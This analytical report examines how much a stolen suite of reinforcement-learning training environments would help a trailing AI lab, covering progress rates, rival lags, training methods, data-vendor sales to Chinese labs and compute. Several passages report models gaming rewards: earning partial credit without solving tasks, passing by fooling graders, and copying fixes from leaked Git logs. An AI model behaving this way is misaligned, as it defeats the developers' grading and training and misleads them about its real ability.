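$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}},$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the highest score it could eventually reach and $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it needs to get halfway there. A model that learns twice as fast gets as far in 12 hours as the older one would in 24. On the log-odds scale, its share of the maximum score rises by $\beta \ln 2$. With $\beta = 0.5$, for example, that would be 0.12 units a month, and with $\beta = 1$ it would be 0.23. Ageing at those rates would be about as fast as in the other series, but the rates depend on the value of $\beta$, and a high score on such a task isn't the same as a high pass rate.

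Nguyen and Fithian warn against extending METR's curve too far. METR's tasks take up to about 30 hours, and difficulty could rise more steeply or more gently with length beyond that.

### Tasks that are hard to check

General progress may overtake messy work much more slowly than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's time-horizon trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80 percent success, extrapolations from METR's data give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal figures at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

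Most environments are closer to METR's tasks than to this kind of office work, because a lab needs clear instructions and a reliable grader to train on them. The slower pace matters more for tasks that a judge model marks against a list of criteria. METR's November update included a few tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing an AI evaluation good enough for METR to use. Faisal reports that no model managed this, but that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below" it. This is progress, but it can't be converted into log-odds.

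### Compared with use in training

Direct training is much faster than general progress. In the software experiment by Decugis and colleagues, one training run multiplied the odds of success by 3.6, which is 1.3 units. At the average rates in the table, general progress takes between 4 and 12 months to produce the same gain.

A lab therefore gains some time by leaving tasks unused, but less than this comparison suggests if it trains on similar ones in the meantime. It makes most sense to store tasks that are still too hard. A task with a pass rate of 2.5 percent has to rise by 2.8 units to reach 30 percent, where it is most useful. At the average rates, that will take 9 to 25 months without anyone working on the task.

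## Whether tasks built for a stronger model suit a weaker one

The log-odds scale that tracks a model's progress over time can also compare two models at a single point in time. If a rival's model trails the owner's by a known distance on this scale, and that distance is the same for every task, the rival's pass rate on a stolen task can be calculated from the owner's. The distance varies for some tasks, but assuming it is constant gives a first idea of which parts of a copied suite would suit a weaker model.

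### Ability minus difficulty

Give each model an ability $a$ and each task a difficulty $d$, and let

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - d,$$

where $p$ is the model's pass rate on the task. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty passes it half the time, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The formula comes from item response theory, a method for scoring exams. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applies it to AI systems in a fuller version, where success rises more sharply with ability on some tasks than on others. The short version ignores that difference.

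If the rival's ability is $g$ units below the owner's, its log-odds of passing any task are the owner's log-odds minus $g$, because the task's difficulty cancels out. The table applies this to a new task that the owner passes 30 percent of the time and a retired one that it passes 90 percent of the time. The numbers are hypothetical. The reward variance, $p(1-p)$, stands for how much a task contributes to training.

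| Model | New task: pass rate | New task: $p(1-p)$ | Retired task: pass rate | Retired task: $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 30% | 0.210 | 90% | 0.090 |
| Rival 1 unit behind | 14% | 0.118 | 77% | 0.178 |
| Rival 3 units behind | 2% | 0.020 | 31% | 0.214 |
| Rival 5 units behind | 0.3% | 0.003 | 6% | 0.054 |

The owner gets more from the new task than any of the rivals do. A rival one unit behind gets a little over half as much as the owner, and a rival three units behind gets about a tenth. The retired task is now too easy for the owner, and these two rivals get about 2 and 2.4 times as much from it as the owner does. But a rival five units behind gets less from it than the owner, because the task is too hard for that rival.

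The rival gets more from a task than the owner does only if $g$ is less than twice the owner's log-odds on it, which can't happen on a task the owner fails more than half the time. A task is most useful to the rival when the rival passes it half the time. The owner passes such a task 73 percent of the time if the rival is one unit behind, 95 percent at three units and 99.3 percent at five. If a lab retired tasks at a 70 percent pass rate, as one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested, its retired tasks would include the best practice material for all three rivals.

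The retired task was also worth 0.214 to the owner when the owner's pass rate on it was 31 percent. In this model the rival follows the same curve later, and so gets no more from the task than the owner did.

### The same comparison for a whole suite

After the third filter, 4,500 of the illustrative suite's 10,000 tasks were in use, 3,500 had been retired and 2,000 were still too hard. The sum of $p(1-p)$ over the tasks in each part, where $p$ is a model's chance of solving a task, roughly measures how useful that part is for training each model. A thousand ideal tasks, which the model solves half the time, would score 250.

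| Part of the suite | Owner | 1 unit behind | 3 units behind | 5 units behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 tasks in use | 792 | 712 | 278 | 48 |
| 3,500 retired tasks | 100 | 230 | 588 | 516 |
| 2,000 tasks too hard for the owner | 31 | 12 | 2 | 0 |

A thief who copied only the tasks in use would get 90 percent of their value to the owner if the thief's model were one unit behind the owner's, 35 percent if it were three units behind, and 6 percent if it were five. If the thief also copied the retired tasks, the full set would be worth about as much to a thief one or three units behind as to the owner, and about 60 percent as much to a thief five units behind.

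Storing retired tasks separately from current ones would therefore help the owner against a distant rival. If a thief reached only the current set, it would miss two thirds of the suite's value if it were three units behind the owner, and nine tenths if it were five units behind. A close rival can use the current tasks almost as well as the owner can, so separate storage would do little against it.

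### How far behind real rivals are

Published estimates measure the lag behind the strongest models in months, mostly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. These models are a reasonable stand-in for those of trailing labs, since several Chinese developers release their best models with open weights.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A lag measured this way grows daily until the next release, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since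 January 2026.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, lagged by four to seven months, depending on task length. GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer exercises.

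The previous section's estimate for single tasks works out to between 0.34 and 0.53 units of progress a month. At that rate, Kimi's three-month lag is between 1.0 and 1.6 units, and a lag of six to seven months is between 2 and 3.7. A rival five units behind would be trailing by nine to fifteen months. With a three-month lag, Kimi would pass the owner's new task 8 to 14 percent of the time, so its developers could train it on most of what the owner is training on now.

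The real distance may be greater, because labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka points out, and an owner trains those models first. The rival's own unreleased models offset some of this. Public tests may also understate the distance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. A stolen suite is more like a private benchmark, since the rival didn't have access to its tasks beforehand. A lag of eight to ten months would be 2.7 to 5.3 units, enough to put most of the owner's new tasks out of the rival's reach.

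### Do models agree about which tasks are hard?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted nearly the same formula to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. In their version,

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big),$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\sigma$ converts log-odds back into a percentage. The slope $\alpha$ differs between benchmarks and reflects how widely the tasks in each one range in difficulty. One capability number per model predicted scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.81.

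On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic puts more effort into code and Google DeepMind into tasks that mix text with other media. A lab's suite presumably covers the skills it has worked on hardest, so a rival that steals the suite is likely to be further behind the lab on those tasks than on a general index of capability.

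Converting a lag into units is also less reliable than the arithmetic above suggests. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 of their capability units a year, so a six-month lag is about 0.28 units. That is 0.28 in log-odds on a benchmark with a slope of 1, but 2.8 on one with a slope of 10. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) adds that the scale of such fitted abilities is arbitrary, because stretching it unevenly can give an equally valid model. It is safest to measure the gap directly by running the rival's model on a sample of the tasks. Even that measurement may become outdated. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) warns that the population of AI systems changes so quickly that difficulties estimated from it may shift too often to be useful.

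A benchmark score averages over many tasks, so it can hide large differences on individual ones. The evidence on individual tasks is thinner and less encouraging. In Koyluoglu's experiments, a stronger model's difficulty labels failed to identify most of the problems that gave a smaller model no signal, though some of that mismatch was noise. Senghaas and colleagues were able to start from a much smaller model's ordering of tasks, but they updated it throughout training. They also went from a weak model to a strong one, the reverse of what a thief would do.

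The two models differ in which tasks they find hard, which helps the rival on some tasks and hurts it on others. Suppose the rival trails the owner by three units on average, with a standard deviation of two across tasks. The rival would then be ahead on about 7 percent of the tasks and more than five units behind on about 16 percent. It could learn from some new tasks that the simple formula rules out, but some retired tasks would still be too hard for it to learn from.

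### A model trained on tasks far beyond it

Verma's 2026 book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* describes one failure in detail. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks, at first with pass-or-fail scores. In the first run, nearly every group of attempts consisted entirely of failures. Within 30 steps, the entropy of the model's token choices fell from 0.42 to 0.03, meaning the choices were almost fixed. Its output shrank to about four tokens, far too short to repair anything.

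Verma took five more versions to make the training stable. The last one ran for 146 steps without collapsing, but the average reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at the end. Only about 5 percent of rollouts passed any test. The best scores came from the same tasks as before, and the model hadn't learned to fix any new bugs.

The later versions gave partial credit for actions such as running commands and producing a code change. This made scores differ within groups, so the model had something to learn from, but it learned to earn the partial credit without solving the task. A weak model can therefore have many groups with differing scores and still make no progress on the task.

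The 5 percent figure is also less promising than it looks. If every task had a 5 percent pass rate, a third of all groups of eight would contain both passes and failures. If a model instead passes a few tasks regularly and never passes the rest, its average can be the same, but most of its groups are useless. Verma's model was probably closer to the second case, since the best scores kept coming from the same tasks. A thief who measured only a stolen suite's average pass rate could overestimate how much of it was usable.

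Verma blames the mismatch between the tasks and the model but also lists other causes, including the small number of tasks, the misdirected partial credit and the lack of feedback before the end of an attempt. The same model was strong on shorter coding and search tasks. Decugis and colleagues had much better results with software repositories. Their model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, was larger and already passed an average of 44 percent of its training tasks at the start. Those tasks came from R2E-Gym, which Verma considers easier to learn from than SWE-bench, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the tasks. It does fit the idea that reinforcement learning needs a reasonable number of early successes to build on.

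### A trailing model trained on tasks prepared for it

The data company Mercor published a more favourable result in September 2026. According to EconoTimes, its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. On 480 separate tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent.

The odds of success nearly doubled. This gain of 0.67 units is about half the gain in the software experiment by Decugis and colleagues. General progress would take about 1.3 to 2 months to produce the same gain at the rates used above for Kimi's lag. Fewer than 2,000 suitable tasks may therefore close roughly half of a lag like Kimi's on one kind of work.

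Mercor sells tasks and chose which result to publish. The gain could also be narrower than it looks if the test tasks closely resembled the training tasks. The more important limitation for a thief is that the specialists prepared these tasks to train this model. The model started at 16 percent, close to the 14 percent that a rival one unit behind would score on the owner's new tasks, so a close rival might benefit similarly from a stolen set. The result is weak evidence about a rival that starts at 2 percent. Mercor's figures also include no stronger model trained on the same tasks, so we can't tell from them which model would have gained more.

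### Making hard tasks usable

A trailing lab has ways to deal with low initial pass rates, and the simplest is to run more rollouts. At a pass rate of 2 percent, a group of 64 rollouts has a 74 percent chance of containing at least one success, but at 0.3 percent the chance is only 17 percent. At Erdil and colleagues' price of $480 a group, each group with a success would cost about $650 for the rival three units behind and $2,800 for the one five units behind. The interviewees' minimum of one success in 64 or 128 rollouts falls between these two pass rates.

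The lab can also give rare successes more weight. Under Dr. GRPO, a task with a 2 percent pass rate counts for 8 percent as much as one with a 50 percent pass rate. MaxRL divides the usual weight by the pass rate, so the 2 percent task counts for nearly twice as much as the 50 percent task. But this doesn't help with the many groups of attempts that contain no successes.

### Hints and partial solutions

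A lab that steals a task can make it easier by giving its model hints. Software tasks like Reflection's come with a reference fix, which the lab could use to tell the model which file contains the weekday bug. The lab can also shorten a long job by starting the model partway through a successful rollout. In the earlier example of a 200-step job, a model that gets each step right 97 percent of the time finishes about 0.2 percent of its attempts. If it only has to do the last 50 steps, it finishes about 22 percent, since $0.97^{50} \approx 0.22$. The lab can then move the starting point earlier as the model improves.

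This works only if the thief has a record of a successful rollout and can restore the software to the right state. The lab must also eventually remove the hints, or the model may never learn to find the file or plan the job on its own.

### Learning from a stronger model first

If the suite includes successful rollouts, the lab can train its model to imitate them before reinforcement learning begins. Decugis and colleagues first trained their smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions to coding and mathematics problems. Imitation can raise a model's pass rate enough for reinforcement learning to work, but the experiments on reusing old rollouts showed that it doesn't always help.

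Verma recommends *on-policy distillation* after imitation. The weaker model makes its own attempts, and at each step a stronger teacher model gives the probability it would have assigned to each possible next token. The weaker model then adjusts its own probabilities towards the teacher's. It gets feedback on every token it writes, so it can learn even from failed attempts.

For this method, the best tasks are ones that the teacher usually solves and the student usually doesn't. A suite built for stronger models has many of them. Finding a teacher is harder. It has to split text into tokens the same way as the student, and the lab needs access to its probabilities, so a thief who stole only the suite couldn't use the owner's model. A trailing lab would probably need a larger model of its own or an open-weight one from the student's family. It would also have to run both models, and Verma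 warns that compressing the teacher to save memory can distort the probabilities the student learns from.

Verma hasn't shown that this fixes the failed software run. The only test used simple mathematics problems that the student could already solve nearly as well as the teacher, and the improvement of about one percentage point was not statistically significant.

### Starting with the retired tasks

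A lab can also leave the hard tasks until later. Verma suggests starting with single terminal commands, then moving to interactive sessions and finally to whole repositories. One person told Barber and Denain that a good mix might contain tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 percent, because the tasks at 0 percent become learnable after some training on the others.

A thief who has the owner's retired tasks can train on those easier tasks first. Suppose each round of training on them multiplies the odds of success on every task by four, as in the earlier worked example. The rival three units behind would raise its success rate on the new task from 2 to 8 percent after one round and to 25 percent after two. The rival five units behind would need three rounds to get from 0.3 to 16 percent. The owner's current tasks in the stolen copy could therefore become more useful to the rival as it trains.

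Those figures probably understate how hard it is for a weaker model to work up to the harder tasks. In the software experiment, the harder tasks improved less than the easier ones. Decugis and colleagues also cite work by Barakat and colleagues (2026) showing that updates from problems of different difficulty can interfere with each other. Practice on retired tasks may carry over to new ones more slowly than the formula assumes, especially if the new tasks need a skill that the old ones don't.

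### What the owner's pass-rate records add

The rival needs to know how hard each stolen task is for its own model to put the tasks in a useful order. Eight trial rollouts cost about $60 per task at the prices above, so testing 10,000 long tasks would cost about $600,000. With the owner's records, the rival could test only 300 tasks, for about $18,000, estimate the gap between its model and the owner's, and predict its pass rates on the other tasks. If the records cover several generations of the owner's models, the rival could find an older model with similar results on the sample and use that model's pass rates for the rest.

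In Koyluoglu's experiments, choosing problems once, from pass rates measured before training, gave half to two thirds of the improvement over random choice that a continuously updated curriculum did. The gain from choosing once was roughly one percentage point of accuracy in the main comparison. But the pass rates came from the same model that Koyluoglu then trained. Records from a different model would probably help less, given how poorly the stronger model's labels identified useless problems.

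The records are more valuable as a starting point that the rival corrects during training. The rival could sort the tasks into bins by the owner's pass rates, then use a method like the Thompson-sampled curriculum to find which bins currently produce mixed groups. An error in the owner's figures would then waste some early rollouts but wouldn't permanently exclude a task.

The records also help with tasks that the rival's model never solves. A lab that sees only failures can't easily tell whether a task is impossible or just too hard for its model without having a person solve it. If the owner's model has passed the task many times, the rival can usually skip that check and keep the task for later. The rival would still want to read a few of the successful rollouts, in case the owner's model passed by fooling the grader.

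## Whether environments are what a trailing lab lacks

Even a copied suite that suits a rival's model very well can do little for the rival if a lack of good tasks isn't limiting its progress. No lab has published how much a stolen suite helped it. But Chinese labs, most of which trail the American leaders, can lawfully buy environments from companies that also supply OpenAI and Anthropic, and those purchases are the best available evidence of how much a copy would help a weaker lab.

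### What Chinese labs buy

On 5 August 2026, Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI labs together spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Roko's Basilisk, an AI newsletter, traces the figure to two entrepreneurs in the data business who were passing on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance, so it is secondhand. The figure covers all kinds of data work, and EconoTimes notes that Forbes gave no separate amount for environments.

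Even at face value, $500 million is only about $83 million for each of the six labs. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending $1 billion in a single year on environments alone, twice the six labs' total.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, followed on 11 November with an investigation that named nine vendors: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. The type of work and the strength of the evidence varied, so they may not all have sold environments. The clearest case is Mercor. Data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

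The founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, which compete with Mercor, then publicly attacked it for selling to China. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company has Chinese clients, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian article from 4 December 2026 that draws on Forbes. He said they account for less than 1 percent of revenue and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

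| Reported sale | Basis | Environments? |
|---|---|---|
| Six Chinese labs, about $500 million a year | Executives' estimates, relayed by two entrepreneurs | Included, share unknown |
| Mercor to Alibaba | Data that ChinaTalk reviewed | Yes, for software engineering |
| Mercor to Chinese clients in general | Its chief executive's confirmation | Not specified |
| AfterQuery to Chinese customers, at least $50 million in recurring revenue | Roko's Basilisk | Not specified |
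| Surge AI to Moonshot and Z.ai | Kourabi and Patel's belief | Yes |

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a financial document that 茄子 (2026) summarises in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Roko's Basilisk puts the Chinese share of revenue at about 2 percent in the second quarter, which would be at least $6 million if revenue didn't fall from the first quarter to the second. The chief executive later gave a figure of less than 1 percent, which works out to under $20 million a year at Mercor's June pace. The two percentages may cover different periods, or the share may have shrunk as other sales grew.

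Either way, Mercor and AfterQuery together account for well under a quarter of the $500 million. The rest must have gone to other vendors, unless the estimate is too high.

Both sides seem to expect more trade. Tencent brought a list of data it wanted on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems to meetings with American vendors. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to two people with knowledge of the plan cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. So at least some trailing labs think they lack material they can't easily make themselves.

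### Whether the purchases improved the models

Kourabi and Patel make the strongest published claim of an effect: they believe Surge's environments did a great deal for Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They reason that when a developer advertises better slide decks and spreadsheets, the improvement comes directly from additional reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but more reinforcement learning also means more compute and often better training methods. Nobody outside the labs can say how much the environments, compute and training methods each contributed without a version of either model that wasn't trained on the purchased environments.

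Mercor's result with a Qwen model at least compares the same model before and after training. It shows that well-prepared tasks can help a trailing model, but it doesn't show whether the model's developer could have made similar tasks.

Forbes also reported that ready-made data may shorten the time Chinese labs spend testing training methods. A lab that receives or steals a suite learns which skills another company thought worth paying for, how that company graded them and how hard it made the tasks.

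A stolen suite can be worth more than lawful sales suggest. According to Kourabi and Patel, most environment start-ups keep their products closed and supply them to labs under exclusive contracts. A Chinese lab therefore can't openly buy much of what the leading labs train on, but a thief might get it.

In other ways, buying environments is more useful than stealing them. A vendor can adapt tasks to a weaker model, repair those that fail, and deliver files in a form the buyer can run. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic requires its vendors to follow specific sandbox frameworks in most domains. If so, someone who stole those environments would have to rebuild the frameworks or convert every task.

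### What a premium for exclusivity measures

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a shared one, and Dagher's argument from exclusivity relies on this figure.

Part of the premium may replace lost sales. If a vendor could sell the same suite to four labs for $s$ each, it would want at least $4s$ to sell it to only one. But according to Kourabi and Patel, most environment start-ups have at most three customers. Three shared sales bring in $3s$, so an exclusive price of $4s$ or $5s$ seems to cover more than lost sales, unless the vendor expected to find more customers.

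The buyer's side is more informative. A lab that pays $4s$ when it could have had the same tasks for $s$ values exclusivity at $3s$ or more. But it may not be worried about weak rivals. OpenAI might pay to keep a suite from Anthropic without considering labs a year behind. It might also want to hide its training priorities, a reason interviewees gave Barber and Denain for building in-house. Exclusive suites may also be better or more closely tailored than shared ones, in which case the two prices are for different goods.

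How long the advantage lasts is a separate matter, and the premium can't settle it. Suppose that keeping rivals out is worth $v_0$ a month at first, and that this value fades steadily with an average life of $\tau$ months. The total is

$$\int_0^\infty v_0\, e^{-t/\tau}\, dt = v_0\,\tau.$$

If a suite costs $400,000 shared and $1.6 million exclusive, exclusivity costs $1.2 million. That price makes sense if exclusion is worth $400,000 a month at first and has an average life of three months. It makes equal sense if exclusion starts at $50,000 a month and has an average life of two years, so $v_0$ and $\tau$ can't be determined separately from one price.

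If vendors sold the same suite of environments at different ages, the discount on older ones would show how fast the value falls. The length of exclusivity terms would also be evidence, because a lab has no reason to pay for two years of exclusivity on tasks it expects to outgrow in six months. Neither figure appears in the published accounts of the market.

### Suites off the shelf

Some vendors also sell finished sets to anyone they accept as a customer. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* offers software repositories, command-line tasks with hidden graders, and simulated office work, all built by the experts who work on the company's projects for leading labs. The software tasks run in the SWE-bench format without conversion. Labs in the company's "Trusted Program" can train on a full dataset, evaluate the resulting model, and pay only if the data improves the measures they care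 about.

This offer reflects the buyer's uncertainty, since a lab often can't tell from looking at a suite whether its model will learn from it. A vendor confident in its product can win a sale by taking on that risk, but the lab still pays for the trial. At the $480 per group that Erdil and colleagues estimated for long tasks, running 2,000 tasks once would cost close to a million dollars. A thief would have to pay the same amount to run the trial, with the same uncertainty about whether its model would learn from the suite.

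Such sets also limit what some stolen material is worth. If a trailing lab can buy a similar suite at the shared price, stealing one saves it only that price and the time a purchase takes. This limit doesn't apply to the exclusive part of a leader's suite, which isn't sold to other labs.

Vendors' experience with older products bears more directly on the theft question. In 钛媒体's October 2026 interview *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, Yunzhong He of Scale AI says labs soon collected most of the easy *rubrics* (lists of marking criteria that experts write for text answers), then turned to coding and to tasks that require the model to use tools. He says demand for text rubrics has shrunk a little but is still large, partly because labs are at different levels.

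That is close to direct market evidence that material the leading labs have moved past is still valuable to others, but it comes from a seller's employee and concerns a category of data, not a particular used set. Yiyou Sun, a Berkeley researcher who took part in the same interview, thinks that rubrics for experts' subjective judgement are still far from sufficient anywhere. If Sun is right, some of the remaining demand comes from leading labs that still need them.

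He also says that every lab currently wants something different from an environment. Some projects accept only programmatic checks, while others combine these with rubrics or human preferences. A suite built for one lab could therefore need new graders before another lab would train on it.

### Labs that build their own

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026. Dagher quotes Lambert's impression that there was "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one and uses it to argue that China can't easily replace what American vendors sell.

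According to *The data industry is still immature*, a summary of what the labs told Lambert, Chinese data companies exist but their quality is relatively poor, so labs usually find it better to build environments themselves. Researchers spend a lot of time building them by hand, and ByteDance and Alibaba have internal annotation teams to help.

This could mean that Chinese labs lack good environments, or that they have learned to do without vendors. American labs build in-house too. OpenAI is setting up its own human-data team, and one founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently, partly to avoid vendors' margins. Mercor's margin was about a third of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Building in-house is therefore not in itself a sign of weakness, but if senior researchers are writing tasks because nobody else can do it well, a copied suite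 would save them some time.

Chinese labs can produce software tasks in bulk. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. At the usual $200 to $2,000 per task, buying that many would cost $5 million to $49 million. The method is public. One project, SWE-rebench, automatically filtered about 450,000 proposed code changes down to 21,336 valid tasks.

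A lab that can do this has little need to steal ordinary bug fixes, but it can't get private code from GitHub. Kourabi and Patel believe demand for coding environments is high enough for buyers to acquire failed start-ups just for their private repositories.

Professional work is harder to collect automatically, and Chinese firms are now recruiting people to supply it. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert platforms pay architects, teachers, engineers and others to turn their own work into training examples. A contributor might assess a company's profitability or draft legal advice. Tencent appears to be doing the same, since 钛媒体's *大厂集体开启AI兼职众包时代* (2026) opens with a lawyer who posted about receiving 100 yuan from the company. In June 2026, the National Data Administration, a government agency,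 called for industry experts to do more of this work, including for reinforcement learning.

The two platforms pay 100 to 500 yuan per task, or roughly $15 to $75. Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. At that share, experts would receive about $130 to $1,300 for a task priced at $200 to $2,000. The products differ, because a finished task also needs a starting state and a tested grader, but the gap suggests that the cost of expert labour won't keep Chinese suites small. Lambert's labs complained about quality, which low piece rates may not improve.

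### Two thirds of Xiaomi's environments leaked answers

The Chinese company Xiaomi released the environments for its MiMo v2.6 model for anyone to use. According to CMLKevin and Sun, two thirds of them had leaks in their Git logs, which list every change to a repository with a description. If a task restores the code to its state before a fix but keeps the later history, the model can look up the answer. In the weekday example, it could find the change labelled as a correction for dates before 1900 and copy it.

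Such a leak does more damage than wasting a task. Suppose a model can really fix the bug in 10 percent of attempts but reads the log in half of them and always passes when it does. Its measured pass rate is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55.$$

In this task, 91 percent of the passes come from reading the log, so training mostly rewards the model for looking up answers. This effect strengthens as the model looks more often. The usual filters would still rate the task as excellent, because 99 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain both passes and failures.

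American developers have had the same problem. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that cheat by checking out future changes to the code. Once someone notices, the lab can easily fix this by deleting the later history. But finding such faults across thousands of environments takes staff, and CMLKevin and Sun report that project leads at Chinese labs prefer to put senior researchers on new capabilities and are unwilling to slow development. CMLKevin and Sun also describe domestic vendors' environments as unreliable. They have a reason to stress the problem, because they hope to audit environments for these labs.

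If they are right, Chinese labs lack tested environments more than they lack environments in general. A leading lab's suite would then be most valuable to them for its graders and for the fixes its owner has already made. But Xiaomi's release slightly lowers the value of a stolen suite, because any rival can now download Xiaomi's environments for free, use the third that are sound, and repair the rest.

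### Learning by imitation instead

The founder who told Barber and Denain that trailing labs lean towards supervised fine-tuning was describing customers from the outside. Another founder said it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much buyers use environments for imitation versus reinforcement learning. Still, a preference for supervised fine-tuning makes sense for a lab with a modest training system, since imitation needs only one good rollout per task.

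A trailing lab may still need environments even if it can train on written examples and ignore the simulated software, because environments can produce those examples. The lab can have a stronger model attempt each task, keep the rollouts that the grader passes, and train its own model to imitate them. One interviewee called a well-designed environment "an effective mechanism for synthetic data generation", but added that this might not drive purchases yet.

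This method costs much less than reinforcement learning. At the rollout length and price Erdil and colleagues assume, one rollout costs $7.50. If the stronger model passes half the time, a successful example costs $15 on average, compared with $480 for one reinforcement learning group of 64 rollouts. For 10,000 tasks, that is $150,000 against $4.8 million, before the cost of updating the model. If a stolen suite already contained successful rollouts, the lab would not need to spend the $150,000.

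Imitation works even on tasks that the trailing lab's model never solves, so the tasks also don't need to closely match the model's ability. The easiest source of examples is the owner's retired tasks, which the owner's models pass nearly every time. A lab that avoids reinforcement learning may therefore get less out of a suite's graders during training, but it can use tasks from a wider range of difficulty.

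The lab does need a stronger model to make the attempts. American companies restrict access to their models in China, though a good open-weight model could do some of the work.

### Rivals' outputs are a weaker substitute

Some trailing labs get around a shortage of environments by collecting the outputs of American models. Dagher cites a finding by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that Chinese labs do this because their country's data industry is immature, and that the practice saves their limited compute. If copied outputs met most of these labs' training needs, a copied suite of environments would add little.

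Developers use another model's outputs mainly to prepare their own model for reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts. A rival's rollouts are a poor replacement for those attempts because they contain choices the model being trained would rarely make and omit the mistakes it does make.

A lab can also get started without a rival's help. It can have its model attempt each task many times, train the model to imitate the few successes, and repeat. This uses more compute than learning from a stronger model but doesn't require one. DeepSeek showed in 2025 that a lab can skip even this step, at least in mathematics and code, when it trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. R1-Zero reasoned well, although its answers were harder to read and sometimes mixed languages.

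Once a model succeeds some of the time, the harder problems are in the environments and the training system. The tasks must be varied enough to teach general skills, the graders must resist cheating and score consistently, and the trainer must handle rollouts that began under an older version of the model. Copying a chatbot's answers solves none of these problems. A stolen suite of environments could supply varied tasks and robust graders, but not the trainer.

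This argument implies that a lack of environments holds back a trailing lab more than a lack of access to its rivals' outputs does, but it has limits. In Verma's failed software run, nearly every early group consisted entirely of failures, which shows that getting started can still be the main obstacle when tasks are long and the model is small. Chinese labs also have plenty of experts at home, so they may train on model outputs because this is cheaper than managing thousands of people, not because they have no other way to get good data.

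### Compute and training systems

Compute may limit a trailing lab more than environments do. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, write that it "arguably" matters most for AI progress. The postings show that Chinese labs still rely on Nvidia's chips, and the United States restricts the sale of those chips to China. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax rent machines from domestic cloud companies and are beginning to build their own data centres. Job postings can't show how much compute any of these labs has.

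The chip restrictions may hinder reinforcement learning less than the first stage of training. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning is used to run the model to produce rollouts, which is the same kind of work as answering users. Wu, Denain and Ho's best guess is that Chinese labs often run models on domestic chips and sometimes use those chips for the later stages of training large models, but rarely for the first stage.

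Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team was using only about 5 percent as much compute on post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, as on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A lab in that position could double its post-training by diverting a twentieth of its pre-training compute. That Qwen hadn't done so suggests that something other than compute was limiting it, such as a lack of good tasks or experience. Qwen may also have chosen to do little post-training. Google's share for Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably under 5 percent at launch, and Google wasn't short of compute or staff.

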